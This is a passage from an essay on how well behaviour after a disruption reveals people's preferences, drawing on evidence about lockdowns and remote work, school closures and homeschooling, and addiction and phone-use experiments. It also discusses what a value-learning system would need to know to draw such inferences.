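The best evidence on how lockdowns affect later behaviour comes from Australia, where some states spent far longer under restrictions than others. After a six-week national lockdown in early 2020, every state followed much the same policy. It locked down when it had an outbreak and reopened once it had eliminated the virus or vaccinated most people. The length of the lockdowns therefore depended mainly on where outbreaks happened. A single breach in Melbourne's hotel quarantine led to a 112-day lockdown.

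*A new equilibrium* (Ketter, Morris and Yu, 2025) compared office workers in Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory with those in the other five states and territories. The first group spent an average of 143 more days in lockdown. The data came from an annual national survey that follows the same people and has included questions about home working since 2002. The sample covered 10,127 employees in large cities.

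From 2002 to 2019 the two groups worked at home equally often. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of hours worked at home rose from 8% to 59% in the three heavily restricted states and from 9% to 23% in the others. Ketter and colleagues subtracted the change in the second group from the change in the first and adjusted for differences in jobs, families and commuting times. They measured persistence by dividing the extra home working in 2022–23, after the restrictions had ended, by the extra home working in 2020–21.

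| Measure of home working | Extra effect in 2020–21 (percentage points) | Extra effect in 2022–23 (percentage points) | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any work at home | 19.6 | 9.5 | 49% |
| A formal agreement with the employer | 21.3 | 10.2 | 48% |
| At least 60% of hours at home | 30.8 | 11.9 | 39% |
| Share of hours at home | 28.0 | 10.0 | 36% |
| Fully remote | 29.1 | 3.1 | 11% |

The 10 extra points in the share of hours amount to about half a day a week. Most people who had been working entirely at home began to split their week between home and the workplace, so the persistence ratio does not mean that 36% of workers stayed at home and the rest went back. Formal agreements rose by about as much as home working in 2022–23, which suggests that most of the lasting increase had the employer's consent.

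Longer lockdowns had larger effects. The ACT had 46 more lockdown days than the comparison states, and its share of hours worked at home rose by an extra 11.2 points during the lockdown years. By 2022–23 the extra was 2.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In New South Wales, with 90 more days, the extra fell from 24.1 points to 8.9, and in Victoria, with 206 more, it fell from 34.9 to 12.3. Victoria had more than twice as many extra lockdown days as New South Wales and more home working afterwards, but it kept about the same fraction of its initial increase (35% against 37%). The comparison is rough, since Victoria was in a long lockdown during both years' interviews and New South Wales only during the second.

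These results make it hard to infer a settled preference from what people do after a disruption. Two groups of workers with the same record for 18 years behaved differently after the restrictions ended, because one group had been under them for longer. If their later choices reflected fixed tastes under the same conditions, the gap would have closed. Some of the gap could reflect learning, because many office workers in the other states had little experience of working at home. The rest must come from changes in what employers offered, how difficult or expensive it would be to go back, or what the workers wanted.

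Ketter and colleagues also considered whether fear of infection kept people at home. Workers in the heavily restricted states reported somewhat more anxiety about COVID, but their general health was no worse, and their spending on meals out and transport had largely recovered by 2022–23. The effect was bigger in Melbourne, which had the longer lockdown, than in Sydney, which is larger and has higher office costs. This counts against the explanation that home working might have spread further in both cities anyway because they are large, with long commutes and expensive offices.

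The link between lockdown length and home working appears weaker outside Australia. Among graduates in large Australian cities, each extra month of lockdown added about 0.082 days of home working a week. Comparisons between countries and within the United States give estimates of 0.021 to 0.028 days. These comparisons show correlations and use cruder measures of lockdowns, but the gap is a reason not to apply the Australian figure everywhere.

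### Desks, leases and houses

Remote work persisted partly because people and firms made changes during the lockdowns that made it harder to return to the office or easier to stay home. Employers cut their office space. In the central business districts of the heavily restricted states, vacancy rates reached 3.5 times their earlier level, while in the other states they fell back from their pandemic peaks. Employers also changed what they advertised. By early 2023, nearly a quarter of new advertisements for office jobs in the restricted states explicitly offered home working, compared with about 15% elsewhere, and the gap lasted through 2024. A worker changing jobs in Melbourne therefore had more remote positions to choose from than an identical worker in Brisbane.

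Workers invested too. Searches for computer monitors, office chairs and Zoom rose in the restricted states during their lockdowns, although Ketter and colleagues could not observe what people bought. Suppose a desk and screen cost 200 units, and a worker's daily discount factor is 0.99, so a daily advantage is worth 100 times as much over the long run. The worker will buy them voluntarily only if home is better than the office by more than 2 units a day. If a lockdown forces the purchase, the money is already spent when the lockdown ends, so the worker will stay at home if home is better by any amount.

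Staying is then good evidence that the worker is better off at home with the desk already there, but not that the worker would have paid for the desk or that someone without one should work at home. A value-learning system that uses this worker's behaviour to advise other people would need information about the purchase.

Moving house has a larger effect, because a longer commute makes every office day worse. In 2022–23, office workers in the restricted states were 3.1 percentage points (16%) more likely to move than those elsewhere, and almost all of the difference came from homeowners. Homeowners who moved settled an extra 60 kilometres from the city centre. If a worker used to prefer the office by one unit a day and the new commute makes each office day two units worse, the worker now prefers home by one, even though their tastes haven't changed. A system planning the worker's next week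 should follow the new behaviour, but a system helping them choose between job offers in the new town shouldn't assume they dislike offices.

The move itself can also be evidence. Homeowners began moving more often only after the lockdowns, when they could judge whether home working would last. Buying a house far from the office after two years of working at home is a slow and expensive decision, so it is probably better evidence of what people want than their office attendance in any given week. But if they moved for the garden or the lower price, the move shows only that they could tolerate working at home.

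### What workers would give up in pay

One way round the employer's limit is to offer people both arrangements and see how much pay they would give up to work at home. Mas and Pallais (2017) did this before the pandemic in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, using the application form for a real national call centre. Each applicant chose between an on-site job with fixed hours and an alternative such as working from home, at randomly varied wages. On average, applicants would accept 8% less pay for the option to work at home. About a quarter of applicants were inattentive to the descriptions, and Mas and Pallais corrected for this. Preferences varied widely, with a quarter of applicants willing to give up at least 14% of their wages, according to Equitable Growth's *Are employees willing to forgo pay for better work schedules?*.

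Barrero, Bloom and Davis reported in 2021 that the average employee would accept a 7% pay cut to work at home two or three days a week. A later calculation from the same survey also gave 7%.

A much larger figure comes from Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025), in *Home Sweet Home*, who studied 1,396 American technology workers choosing between real jobs in 2023 and 2024. Each had at least two alternatives, such as a new offer and their current position. Cullen and colleagues fitted the softmax rule to these choices, with the value of a job given by

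1.239 × log(pay) + 0.367 if the job is partly or fully remote

The average worker would give up about 25% of pay to work remotely, since a remote job is as attractive as an office job when it pays exp(−0.367/1.239) ≈ 0.74 times as much. For an office job paying $239,000, the sample average, the equally attractive remote job would pay about $178,000. Cullen and colleagues report the same 25% in the published version, which is based on over 3,000 employees.

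Cullen and colleagues' estimate may be three to five times the earlier ones partly because technology workers earn more and can do more of their work at home. When they restricted the Barrero survey to people in information technology earning over $150,000, the acceptable pay cut rose from 7% to 15.8%. Their own estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5% to 40.7%, which includes 15.8%.

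Cullen and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the difference between real and hypothetical choices. Workers answering a survey may understate what they would give up because they fear employers will use their answers to cut pay. That is plausible, but Mas and Pallais offered a national survey sample similar hypothetical choices and got results very close to those from their job applicants, which suggests that well-designed hypothetical questions can be fairly accurate.

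The low weight on pay is another possible reason. By this formula, a worker offered two equally paid jobs picks the remote one only 59% of the time, and picks a job with double the pay only about 70% of the time. Well-paid jobs may have drawbacks that the data don't record, such as longer hours. If so, the model will understate how much workers care about pay and overstate how much pay they would give up to work at home. Adding controls for employers' ratings, benefits and locations left the estimate about the same or slightly higher, but these controls cover only some of the possible drawbacks.

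These workers usually didn't have to accept lower pay to work remotely. Cullen and colleagues compared salaries for people with the same employer, job title, location and level of experience, and found that remote positions paid 1.1% more than in-person ones. Accepting a remote job at equal pay shows some preference for remote work, but it doesn't show that the worker would take a 25% pay cut for it.

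### Leaving after a mandate

Resignations are informative because the worker has given something up to reject the arrangement. *Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain* (Ding, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines mandates at 54 large technology and financial firms. An earlier version of the research, which used 3 million LinkedIn profiles, found that the rate of departures rose by 14% after the mandates (Fortune, 2024). Skilled and senior employees were the most likely to leave, and the firms had more trouble filling the vacancies. *Some of the most talented, high-ranking workers at Apple, Microsoft, and SpaceX* (Thier, 2024) describes another, earlier study, which found that senior staff left those three companies after mandates.

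If 10 in every 100 employees would normally leave in a year, a 14% rise means only 1.4 more leave after a mandate. Those 1.4 probably had a strong preference for home, but the 88.6 who stayed may have liked the office, disliked it slightly, or hated it and had nowhere else to go. Senior staff are the most likely to have another offer, so a higher departure rate among them doesn't show that they dislike the office most. Ding and colleagues note that some executives regard a mandate as a quiet way to reduce the workforce, and firms that want fewer staff may lose people for other reasons at the same time.

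### The employers' case

Employers have reasons for mandates that workers may not consider when choosing for themselves. For example, an experienced employee may gain little from coming in, while a new colleague at the next desk learns a lot. *The Value of One Office Day a Month* (2026) reports a randomised trial at a large multinational, which assigned 248 customer-service employees either to stay fully remote or to come in together one day a month. After nine months, those who came in handled 7.8% more calls an hour. They also spent 36 more minutes communicating with colleagues in the week after an office visit. The trial is good evidence for some time together, but it tested only one day a month, and many mandates require three to five days a week.

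Mas and Pallais infer that home working was expensive for employers to provide before the pandemic, because it was rare even though many applicants would have taken a pay cut for it. Only about 10% of hourly workers had such an arrangement. If employers were acting sensibly, providing it must have cost them at least 21% of wages. Since then, the technology has improved and managers have gained experience with remote work, so the cost is presumably lower now.

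A mandate can give workers something they want but can't arrange individually. Suppose two teammates each value a day at home at 0, a day in the office together at 1 and a day in the office alone at −1. If p is the probability that the other will be there, going in has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so each goes in only if p is above one half. Both therefore stay at home if they expect each other to, even though they would both go in and be happier if they expected each other to be there.

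A lockdown can move this pair from the better outcome to the worse one, and they may stay there after it ends even though their tastes haven't changed and switching carries no penalty. An observer would conclude from their behaviour that both prefer home. A mandate would bring them back together, and both would be glad of it. But they would also comply if being in the office together were worth −0.5 to each of them and refusing would leave them even worse off, so their compliance doesn't show that the mandate helped them. A better test would be to lift the mandate once the team had settled back in and see whether people kept coming.

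### In the office, on a video call

People who went back to the office often found that working there had changed. *Remote Work from the Office* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey that asked 1,835 full-time American workers with college degrees about their most recent day in the office. About half of these days consisted entirely of video calls or solo work. Among the respondents, 70.6% had at least one teammate who was not in the office that day, and 37% had at least one online meeting even though everyone in it was in the same building.

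People also worked alone in offices before the pandemic, and the survey has no 2019 equivalent to compare with. But Emanuel and Harrington also used national time diaries, which show that Americans now spend more time physically alone on office days than they did before the pandemic. At one Fortune 500 company, four in ten employees belong to a team whose members are all assigned to the same office, down from eight in ten before the pandemic. Much of the dispersal therefore comes from hiring and team structure, which an employee can't change by coming into the office.

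Managers and workers agree that the main attraction of the office is seeing colleagues. Eric Yuan, the chief executive of Zoom, called staff back, saying that people can't debate each other well over Zoom. But an employee whose team is now spread over several cities can't go back to working beside them, even if the building is open and no mandate applies. Going in would mean commuting to join video calls. An employee who stays home for that reason might still prefer the office of 2019 to both current options. A system that recorded them as having tried both and chosen home would wrongly treat today's office as equivalent to the one they had in 2019.

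Emanuel and Harrington also report that people come in about one day a week less than their employers mandate. An employer's written policy is therefore a poor guide to e, the number of home days actually allowed. Where managers overlook the missing day, taking it is a fairly free choice and suggests a preference for working at home. But it is hard to tell whether those employees dislike the office itself or only an office without their team.

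### Which office days are evidence?

Few large employers leave the decision to the worker. Of the Fortune 200 companies in the Savills report, 55% set a fixed number of office days and 27% put the office first. Only 16.5% had flexible hybrid policies and 1.5% put remote work first. These are shares of companies, not employees, but they suggest that premise 1 holds for a minority of office workers at such firms. Evidence from the other workers needs to be interpreted differently.

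| What an observer sees | What it shows about the worker's preference |
|---|---|
| Fewer home days than the employer allows | How many home days the worker wants, given who else comes in |
| As many home days as the employer allows | The smallest number the worker might want |
| Full attendance under an enforced mandate | Almost nothing |
| Resigning over a mandate, or defying it at some risk | A preference for home strong enough to outweigh the cost |
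| Taking a remote job over a better-paid office job | A preference for the remote job, which may have other attractions |
| More home working in states with longer lockdowns | Little about what anyone prefers, but strong evidence that later behaviour depends on the length of the shock |

A value-learning system with access to a worker's calendar could learn only which days the worker went to the office. To infer the worker's preferences from those days, it would also need information about what the employer permits in practice and which colleagues were there. The worker could supply both in a minute, and one day in the office by choice could then be better evidence of those preferences than a year of required attendance.

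## Schooling: was the alternative given a fair trial?

The argument's second premise is that people gave the replacement a fair trial. Most office workers who went home in 2020 kept the same job and colleagues, but schoolchildren lost the classroom and got lessons that their teachers had to put together in a hurry, often for children too young to use a computer alone. Most of these children went back when classrooms reopened. School closures had given millions of families a long trial of remote lessons, but only as an emergency measure, and parents usually made the choice afterwards, rather than the children who had taken the lessons.

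### What families could choose in 2020

By the end of March 2020 every public school in the United States had switched to remote teaching, which continued until the summer. After that, a family's options depended on where it lived, because most states left the decision to local school districts. That autumn, 57% of pupils in district schools had only remote lessons, 24% were in classrooms and 19% had a hybrid of the two, according to survey figures cited in *The Revealed Preferences for School Reopening* (Dee, Huffaker and colleagues, 2023). Only 18% of private-school pupils were fully remote. Many parents didn't learn their district's plan until shortly before term began (Musaddiq, Stange and colleagues, 2021, *The Pandemic's Effect on Demand for Public Schools, Homeschooling, and Private Schools*), and some districts kept changing their plans after that.

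Accounts differ on what American parents wanted at the time. Dee and colleagues cite surveys in which parents' preferences largely matched what the districts chose. Public Health Post's *How COVID-19 Affected U.S. Public School Enrollments* says that nobody consulted parents, and suggests most would have preferred classrooms, partly so they could return to normal working hours. Both accounts could be right if parents supported remote lessons while infections were high but would have wanted classrooms in an ordinary year.

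A family that disliked its district's decision often had to leave the public schools to get anything else. Private schools were the main way into a classroom when public lessons were remote. In districts with open classrooms, parents who feared infection could homeschool their children, although some of these districts also offered a remote option. Families seem to have left for these reasons. Musaddiq and colleagues used pupil records from Michigan and a national survey, and found that private schooling rose more where public schools were remote, while homeschooling rose more where they were open.

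Dee and colleagues measured the effect of remote teaching on enrolment in 875 districts, which taught 35% of American public-school pupils. The districts that chose remote teaching had already been losing about 0.5% of their pupils a year relative to those that opened classrooms. After allowing for that trend, they estimated that remote-only teaching increased the enrolment loss from 2.6% to 3.7%. Hybrid teaching had no clear effect. Nationally, the extra 1.1 points amount to about 300,000 pupils, roughly a quarter of the 1.1 million fall in public-school enrolment that autumn.

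The 1.1 points are a net figure. Remote lessons probably drove some families out and kept some frightened ones in, so the share who left because of remote lessons may be higher than 1.1 points. Most families stayed enrolled whatever their district offered, but like office workers who comply with a mandate, they may have liked the arrangement or just had no good alternative.

### Who went back

The most detailed record of individual children comes from Michigan. In *The Stickiness of Pandemic-Driven Disenrollment from Public Schools*, Bacher-Hicks, Musaddiq and colleagues (2023) followed pupils who had left the state's public schools by autumn 2020. A year later, with most schools teaching in person again, 55% were back. Before the pandemic, only 24% of leavers returned within a year. About half of those who left for homeschooling returned, but only about a fifth of those who left for private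 school did.

The overall figure is higher than either of these because about half of the leavers were in neither group, having moved to another state or left for unrecorded reasons. For the total to reach 55%, about two-thirds of this half must have returned, which would make them more than 60% of all the children who returned. So an observer doesn't know what most of the returning children had been trying instead.

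The private-school families probably came closest to giving the alternative a fair trial. They knew public school from before the pandemic, and most private schools were teaching in classrooms. Their children may have stayed because changing schools again would have been disruptive, but having to pay fees gave parents a reason to reconsider every year. Homeschooling families had a less typical year because many of the clubs and other activities that are normally part of a home education were closed or restricted.

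The disruption had also not fully ended by autumn 2021. Some families with a vulnerable member still feared infection, and many schools closed briefly that December because of a new variant. Pupils in Michigan's elementary and middle schools continued to leave at rates more than 25% above normal, even though classrooms had reopened. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues could see this only because they tracked individual pupils. Total enrolment alone would not have shown whether the pupils who left in 2020 had stayed away or had come back while others left.

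In Massachusetts, the shift away from public schools lasted at least until autumn 2024. Education Next's *School Enrollment Shifts Five Years After the Pandemic* compares enrolment then with the 2015–2019 trend. Local public schools had 1.9% fewer pupils than the trend predicted, private schools had 15.6% more, and homeschooling was 50% higher. Francis and Goodman, who did the research, give smaller increases of 14% and 45% in a paper with the same title.

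Private schools in Massachusetts had 0.7% fewer pupils than in 2019, but the earlier trend pointed to a fall of about 14%. Their apparent gain therefore depends on whether that decline would have continued for another five years. The rise in homeschooling doesn't depend on the trend, because 56% more children were homeschooled than in 2019. The number had more than doubled in the first autumn of the pandemic, so at most a little over half of that initial increase remained. Austin (2026) reported in *Boston Focus, 5.29.26* that public and private enrolment in the state fell again in 2025–26 while homeschooling grew.

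Money also affected who stayed away. In the richest fifth of Massachusetts districts, public enrolment was 5.7% below trend, compared with 1% in the rest. Parents in rich districts may like private schools more, or they may just find it easier to keep paying for them.

Public enrolment can also fall without any family changing its mind about schooling. *What's Driving K-12 Enrollment Declines?* (Stone, 2026) cites falling birth rates and changes in immigration, along with a federal projection that American public schools will have 46.9 million pupils in 2031, down from roughly 49 million before the pandemic. According to *Why public schools nationwide are facing a massive drop in student enrollment* (Mann, 2026), deportations of immigrant families are adding to the decline. Comparing enrolment with its earlier trend accounts for a steady fall in births but not for a sudden rise in deportations.

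Education Next reports that Black, Hispanic and lower-income families were more likely to support remote schooling or switch to homeschooling early in the pandemic, but their children's public enrolment has since largely recovered, while white and Asian enrolment remains below trend. The earlier answers may still have been sincere, because a parent asked in 2020 was comparing remote lessons with a classroom in the middle of a pandemic. A value-learning system that applied the same answer in 2022, without accounting for the pandemic conditions in which it was given, would have recommended a virtual school to a family that wanted the classroom back.

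### Homeschooling and virtual schools since 2020

*Homeschool Participation* (Watson, 2025) found that American homeschooling dipped briefly after the disruption ended, then grew in most states that publish figures. Many researchers had expected it to fall back. Watson also created the Homeschool Hub, a Johns Hopkins University project that collects state data. Its report on 21 states found more growth in 2023–24, but its researchers attributed none of that year's growth to the pandemic, according to Fox News' *Idaho homeschooling ‘continues to grow’*. *Why homeschooling numbers are rising in some areas* (Meisner, 2026) reports that some families who started during the pandemic have made homeschooling a long-term choice. But if half of the early homeschoolers returned to school within a year, as in Michigan, many of today's homeschooling families must be new to it.

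The size of the national increase depends on the survey. The National Center for Education Statistics (2024) asks parents whether their children learn at home. Its total for 2022–23 combines two groups. Homeschooled children made up 3.4%, a figure relayed by Crosswalk, and Pew Research Center describes another 1.8% as attending virtual schools full-time but not considered homeschooled by their parents. A Census Bureau survey put homeschooling alone at nearly 6% for the same year, and NHERI, a homeschooling research institute, gives 6.5% for 2024–25 from Census data.

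| Measure, United States | Before the closures | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households with school-age children that homeschool at least one | 4.5% (February 2020) | 7.3% (autumn 2020) | Musaddiq and colleagues |
| Children taught at home, including in full-time virtual schools | 3.7% (2018–19) | 5.2% (2022–23) | NCES |
| Children in full-time virtual schools and not considered homeschooled | Under 1% (2018–19) | 1.8% (2022–23) | Pew Research Center |
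| Children homeschooled, by Census figures | No comparable figure | Nearly 6% (2022–23); 6.5% (2024–25) | Crosswalk; NHERI |

The two surveys differ by more than two percentage points for the same school year, which is more than the total increase NCES found. The often-quoted doubling of homeschooling, from 2.8% in 2019 to nearly 6%, appears to come from comparing one survey with the other. Within the NCES survey, traditional homeschooling rose only slightly, and The Hechinger Report notes a much larger increase in full-time virtual schooling.

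Far more parents approve of homeschooling than do it. In polls for EdChoice, a group that promotes school choice, the share of American parents who viewed it favourably rose from 55% in March 2020 to 63% in April 2023, according to its *Johns Hopkins Launches Homeschool Hub*. At most about 6% of children were homeschooled that year. Some of the parents who approved may have wanted to homeschool and been unable to, but many probably meant only that other families should be free to.

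### A long trial of the wrong thing

More than half of American public-school pupils had only remote lessons in autumn 2020, yet two years later fewer than 3% attended a virtual school full time. This is weak evidence that families rejected online schooling in general, because what they had tried was classroom lessons moved onto video calls, during a frightening year when pupils couldn't see friends afterwards. The Tube commuters also tried their alternatives in poor conditions, on crowded trains, but only for two days.

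Let g be the advantage of the classroom over a well-planned online school for a particular family, and let c be how much worse emergency teaching was than the well-planned kind. If the family judges all online schooling by its own experience, it goes back to the classroom with probability

P(going back) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + c)))

when σ is one. Suppose c is 3. A family for whom the classroom is better by one unit (g = 1) then goes back with probability 0.98, and a family for whom a good online school would be better by one unit (g = −1) goes back with probability 0.88. The likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so an observer who started with even odds should now be 53% confident that the classroom is better for them. Staying online after such a poor trial is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 6.6 in favour of online schooling.

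Parents may partly allow for the circumstances. If the family discounts half of the extra misery, the probabilities of going back become 0.92 and 0.62, and the ratio rises to about 1.5. An observer would therefore need to know what the parents thought had gone wrong, because a parent who blames the video calls has learned something different from one who blames the pandemic.

After a year of emergency lessons, a family knows very well what those lessons are like, but not how a school that had planned to teach online would compare. A longer trial doesn't fix this, and may even do harm by making the family more confident about an option it has never tried.

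The families who went back may still have been right about online schooling. Dee and colleagues cite pre-pandemic figures showing that graduation rates at fully online high schools were 34 percentage points below the American average. Pupils who choose such schools may already have been struggling, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the teaching. But studies of individual online courses also found worse results than in classrooms. This evidence comes from schools and courses designed to be online, so it is more relevant than anything families did after the closures.

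Low enrolment in virtual schools before 2020 is harder to interpret, because families with young children may not have had the option. About 375,000 American pupils attended a fully online public school in 2019, less than 1% of the total. But of the 21 states that ran virtual schools, only four offered online classes to elementary pupils.

### Benefits that needed everyone at home

A closure can also make learning at home look better than it normally is. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues suggest that some children found unexpected benefits at home, such as less bullying or better mental health. A child who was bullied at school could keep that benefit by homeschooling, but other benefits would end when everyone else went back. During the closure, a child at home wasn't missing anything at school, because nobody was there. A father whose office had closed could help with schoolwork during the day,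 but he may not be able to once his employer wants him back.

Suppose home is better for a child than school by two units during a closure, when everyone is at home, but worse by one unit once classmates are back at school and parents are back at work. Parents who assume home will stay as good as it was during the closure will keep the child there with probability 0.88, while parents who foresee the change will do so with probability 0.27. An observer who sees the child stay at home may mistake the parents' misjudgement for an informed preference.

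Families should discover such mistakes over time, because they will notice when the benefit disappears. Some of the Michigan children who left for homeschooling in 2020 and were back in 2021 may have had parents who were disappointed in this way. But parents who had kept their children at home only to avoid infection would also have sent them back, and the enrolment records don't distinguish between the two groups. Knowing when each parent's workplace reopened would help. If children returned to school mainly when their parents' offices reopened, rather than when infections fell, homeschooling had probably depended on having an adult at home.

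Bacher-Hicks and colleagues also mention that lasting remote work could make homeschooling practical for more families. For parents who still work at home, the closure was a reasonable trial of combining homeschooling with remote work, but it could be a poor guide for parents who have returned to a workplace.

### Parents choose and children attend

Unlike commuters, who choose the train for themselves, parents who choose a school are deciding mainly how their child will spend the day. Their choice combines what they think is good for the child, what the child wants and what the household can manage.

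Suppose that in one family, school is two units better than home for the child but one unit worse for the parents. In another, school is one unit worse for the child but two units better for the parents, because it lets them work. If both sets of parents weigh their own interests and the child's equally, school comes out one unit ahead in each family, and each sends the child back with probability 0.73. Enrolment records therefore can't show that the second child would have been better off at home.

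Childcare probably played a large part in many parents' decisions. Dee and colleagues found that remote-only teaching reduced enrolment by 3% to 4% in kindergarten (children of about five) and by about 1% in the next five grades, with no clear effect in high school. This pattern could reflect childcare needs, the difficulty of remote lessons, or both, because young children need the most supervision and also find it hardest to learn from a screen. But some parents kept kindergarten-age children in daycare instead, which suggests that having an adult to look after the child mattered at least as much as the lessons. These children also had no classroom to go back to, so their later enrolment was a first choice, not a return.

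Parents' stated reasons don't settle what the children want either. Crosswalk reports the reasons that American homeschooling parents called important in the 2022–23 federal survey, including concern about the environment of other schools (83%), a desire to provide moral instruction (75%), an emphasis on family life (72%) and a desire to provide religious instruction (53%). NCES asked only the parents, so the survey doesn't show whether their children share these aims.

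This makes the fifth premise, that a free and informed choice deserves weight, harder to apply. We respect the commuter's choice of train partly because the commuter has to live with it, and that reason is weaker when a parent chooses and a child attends. Parents often know their children well and can see further ahead, so their judgement is still good evidence of what is good for a child. But it is only second-hand evidence of what the child prefers. A tutoring system that treated a child's return to the classroom as the child's own judgement of online lessons would be learning from the parents' judgement instead.

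Comparing households could help separate a preference for school from a need for childcare. If parents who work at home send their children back as often as parents who can't, childcare is unlikely to be the main reason. Teenagers are also informative, because they need less supervision and usually have more say. Enrolment in Michigan's high schools stayed roughly on trend throughout, which is consistent with older pupils wanting to stay. However, many had only a year or two left and little reason to start again elsewhere.

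### What absence can show

Attendance reflects a pupil's own behaviour more closely than enrolment does. In Massachusetts, 20% of public-school pupils were chronically absent in 2024, compared with 13% in 2019, and Education Next reports a similar rise across the United States. Chronic absence usually means missing at least a tenth of school days for any reason, so a pupil can count as having gone back while missing a day every fortnight.

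Other families leaving public schools explains very little of this rise. Local public schools in Massachusetts lost 4.2% of their pupils between 2019 and 2024. Even if all of those pupils had attended regularly, their departure would have raised the chronic absence rate only from 13% to 13.6%. Most of the increase must come from pupils who would have attended regularly before, or from newcomers who attend less.

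Some of them may have discovered during the closures that they could keep up from home. Others may be ill or anxious, look after a younger brother, or have parents who now keep them at home with every cough. With young children, the absence is usually the parents' decision. The school may also have become a worse place. In a late 2024 survey, 72% of American teachers and school leaders said pupils' behaviour was worse than in 2019. As with the changed office, a pupil who stays away for that reason might still prefer the school of 2019.

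A missed day also doesn't show what the pupil would choose instead. Someone who skips a chemistry lesson to stay in bed hasn't chosen online chemistry. The pattern of absences could help narrow down the reasons, since a pupil who misses every Friday probably has a different reason from one who misses three weeks in January. Schools could also ask pupils why they were absent, at least if they are teenagers.

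## Relapse, adaptation and changed tastes

A smoker spends two weeks in a hospital that bans smoking, then buys cigarettes on the way home. The smoker is again free to choose, has experienced both smoking and not smoking, and has spent money and gone to a shop to start again. In the model of switching costs, going back when it takes effort had a likelihood ratio of 5.7, the strongest evidence in the table. Yet the smoker may have said for years that they want to quit, and may still want to.

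The trial was not quite fair, because withdrawal makes the first weeks without cigarettes harder than later ones. But the main problem is with the argument's fourth and fifth premises. The fourth is that the disruption did not change the person's tastes, and the fifth is that a value-learning system should promote a free and informed choice.

### Two theories of relapse

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addiction can be rational. In their theory, each cigarette adds to a stock of past smoking, which fades when the person stops. A larger stock can leave the smoker worse off overall, but it makes the next cigarette more valuable. The smoker understands this and follows the plan that gives the highest total utility over time.

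A simplified version shows how relapse can depend on the length of the stay. Let S be the stock. Suppose it is 1 for a regular smoker and shrinks by 4% with each day off cigarettes, and that a cigarette brings a benefit of 1 + 4S at a cost of 3 in money and health. Someone who thinks only about today smokes if

1 + 4S > 3

or in other words if S is above 0.5. After two weeks in hospital S is 0.56, so the smoker relapses. After three weeks it is 0.42, and the same smoker stays off. Looking ahead would move the threshold, but strong addictions in Becker and Murphy's theory still have one, which is how they explain people who quit abruptly and for good.

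On this account, the relapse is a sincere choice by someone whose past smoking has changed what they enjoy. It does not show that they would take up smoking from scratch, since at S = 0 a cigarette brings a benefit of only 1. But given their habit, smoking is the better option for them, and a machine that hid the cigarettes would harm them. Becker and Murphy thought that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them.

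Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2004 that much addictive behaviour is a mistake. Past use makes people sensitive to cues, such as the smell of smoke or the first coffee of the day. A cue can put them in a "hot" state, in which they use the substance regardless of their preferences. The rest of the time they are in a "cold" state and make sensible choices, including about how to avoid cues. If a cue has a 10% chance of triggering the hot state on any given day, 96% of people who would otherwise not smoke will do so at least once in 30 days.

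An observer can no longer learn much from the effort of going back either. Suppose half of the smokers meet a cue on the way home and buy cigarettes regardless of the effort, while the other half choose by the softmax rule with a switching cost of 2. A smoker who prefers smoking by one unit then goes back with probability 0.63, and one who prefers to stay off by one unit goes back with probability 0.52. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, compared with 5.7 if all the smokers chose by the softmax rule.

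The two theories predict different behavior when people are calm. Bernheim and Rangel's smoker has a reason to pay for a device that only removes options, while Becker and Murphy's has none because they stick to their own plans. Becker and Murphy's smoker also starts cutting down as soon as they hear that cigarette prices will rise next month, because a smaller habit will then be cheaper to keep up.

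### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested both predictions on phone use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from that time over three weeks, and learned of the payment three weeks in advance. A second random draw gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app, with any change taking effect the next day.

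The results fit poorly with rational addiction. Participants correctly predicted that cutting down during the paid weeks would lower their use afterwards, but their reduction beforehand was at most 12% of what a forward-looking model implied. They also wanted the limits. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them in place until the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limit-setting tool, which reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

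The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day while they lasted. The paid group still used these apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the next three. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. An observer who inferred preferences from people's return most of the way to their old use would instead conclude that they had wanted roughly that much screen time all along.

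That estimate depends on what counts as a self-control problem. In the model, it means using more than you would have chosen for yourself in advance, so the earlier plan is the standard for judging the later choice. Participants in both treatments said that their actual screen time had moved closer to their ideal, which is some evidence that they still agreed with their earlier plans. But the surveys had guided people through setting limits to match that ideal, and the participants had all volunteered for a study of their phone use.

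Participants also differed widely. In a policy brief that revisits the experiment, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. They add that habit alone need not be harmful, since it may reflect learning or an investment with later benefits. A system that treated every return to Instagram as a relapse would misjudge many of these people.

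In an earlier experiment that took the option away altogether, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*) paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Compared with a control group, the participants who deactivated spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported slightly higher well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than the control group and valued it less.

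The lower valuations could mean that people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, and that the later figure corrects the earlier one. Or the habit may have faded during the break, as in Becker and Murphy's theory, in which case both figures were accurate when given. "The Welfare Effects of Social Media" leans towards the first reading, suggesting that the usual measures may overstate what Facebook is worth to its users.

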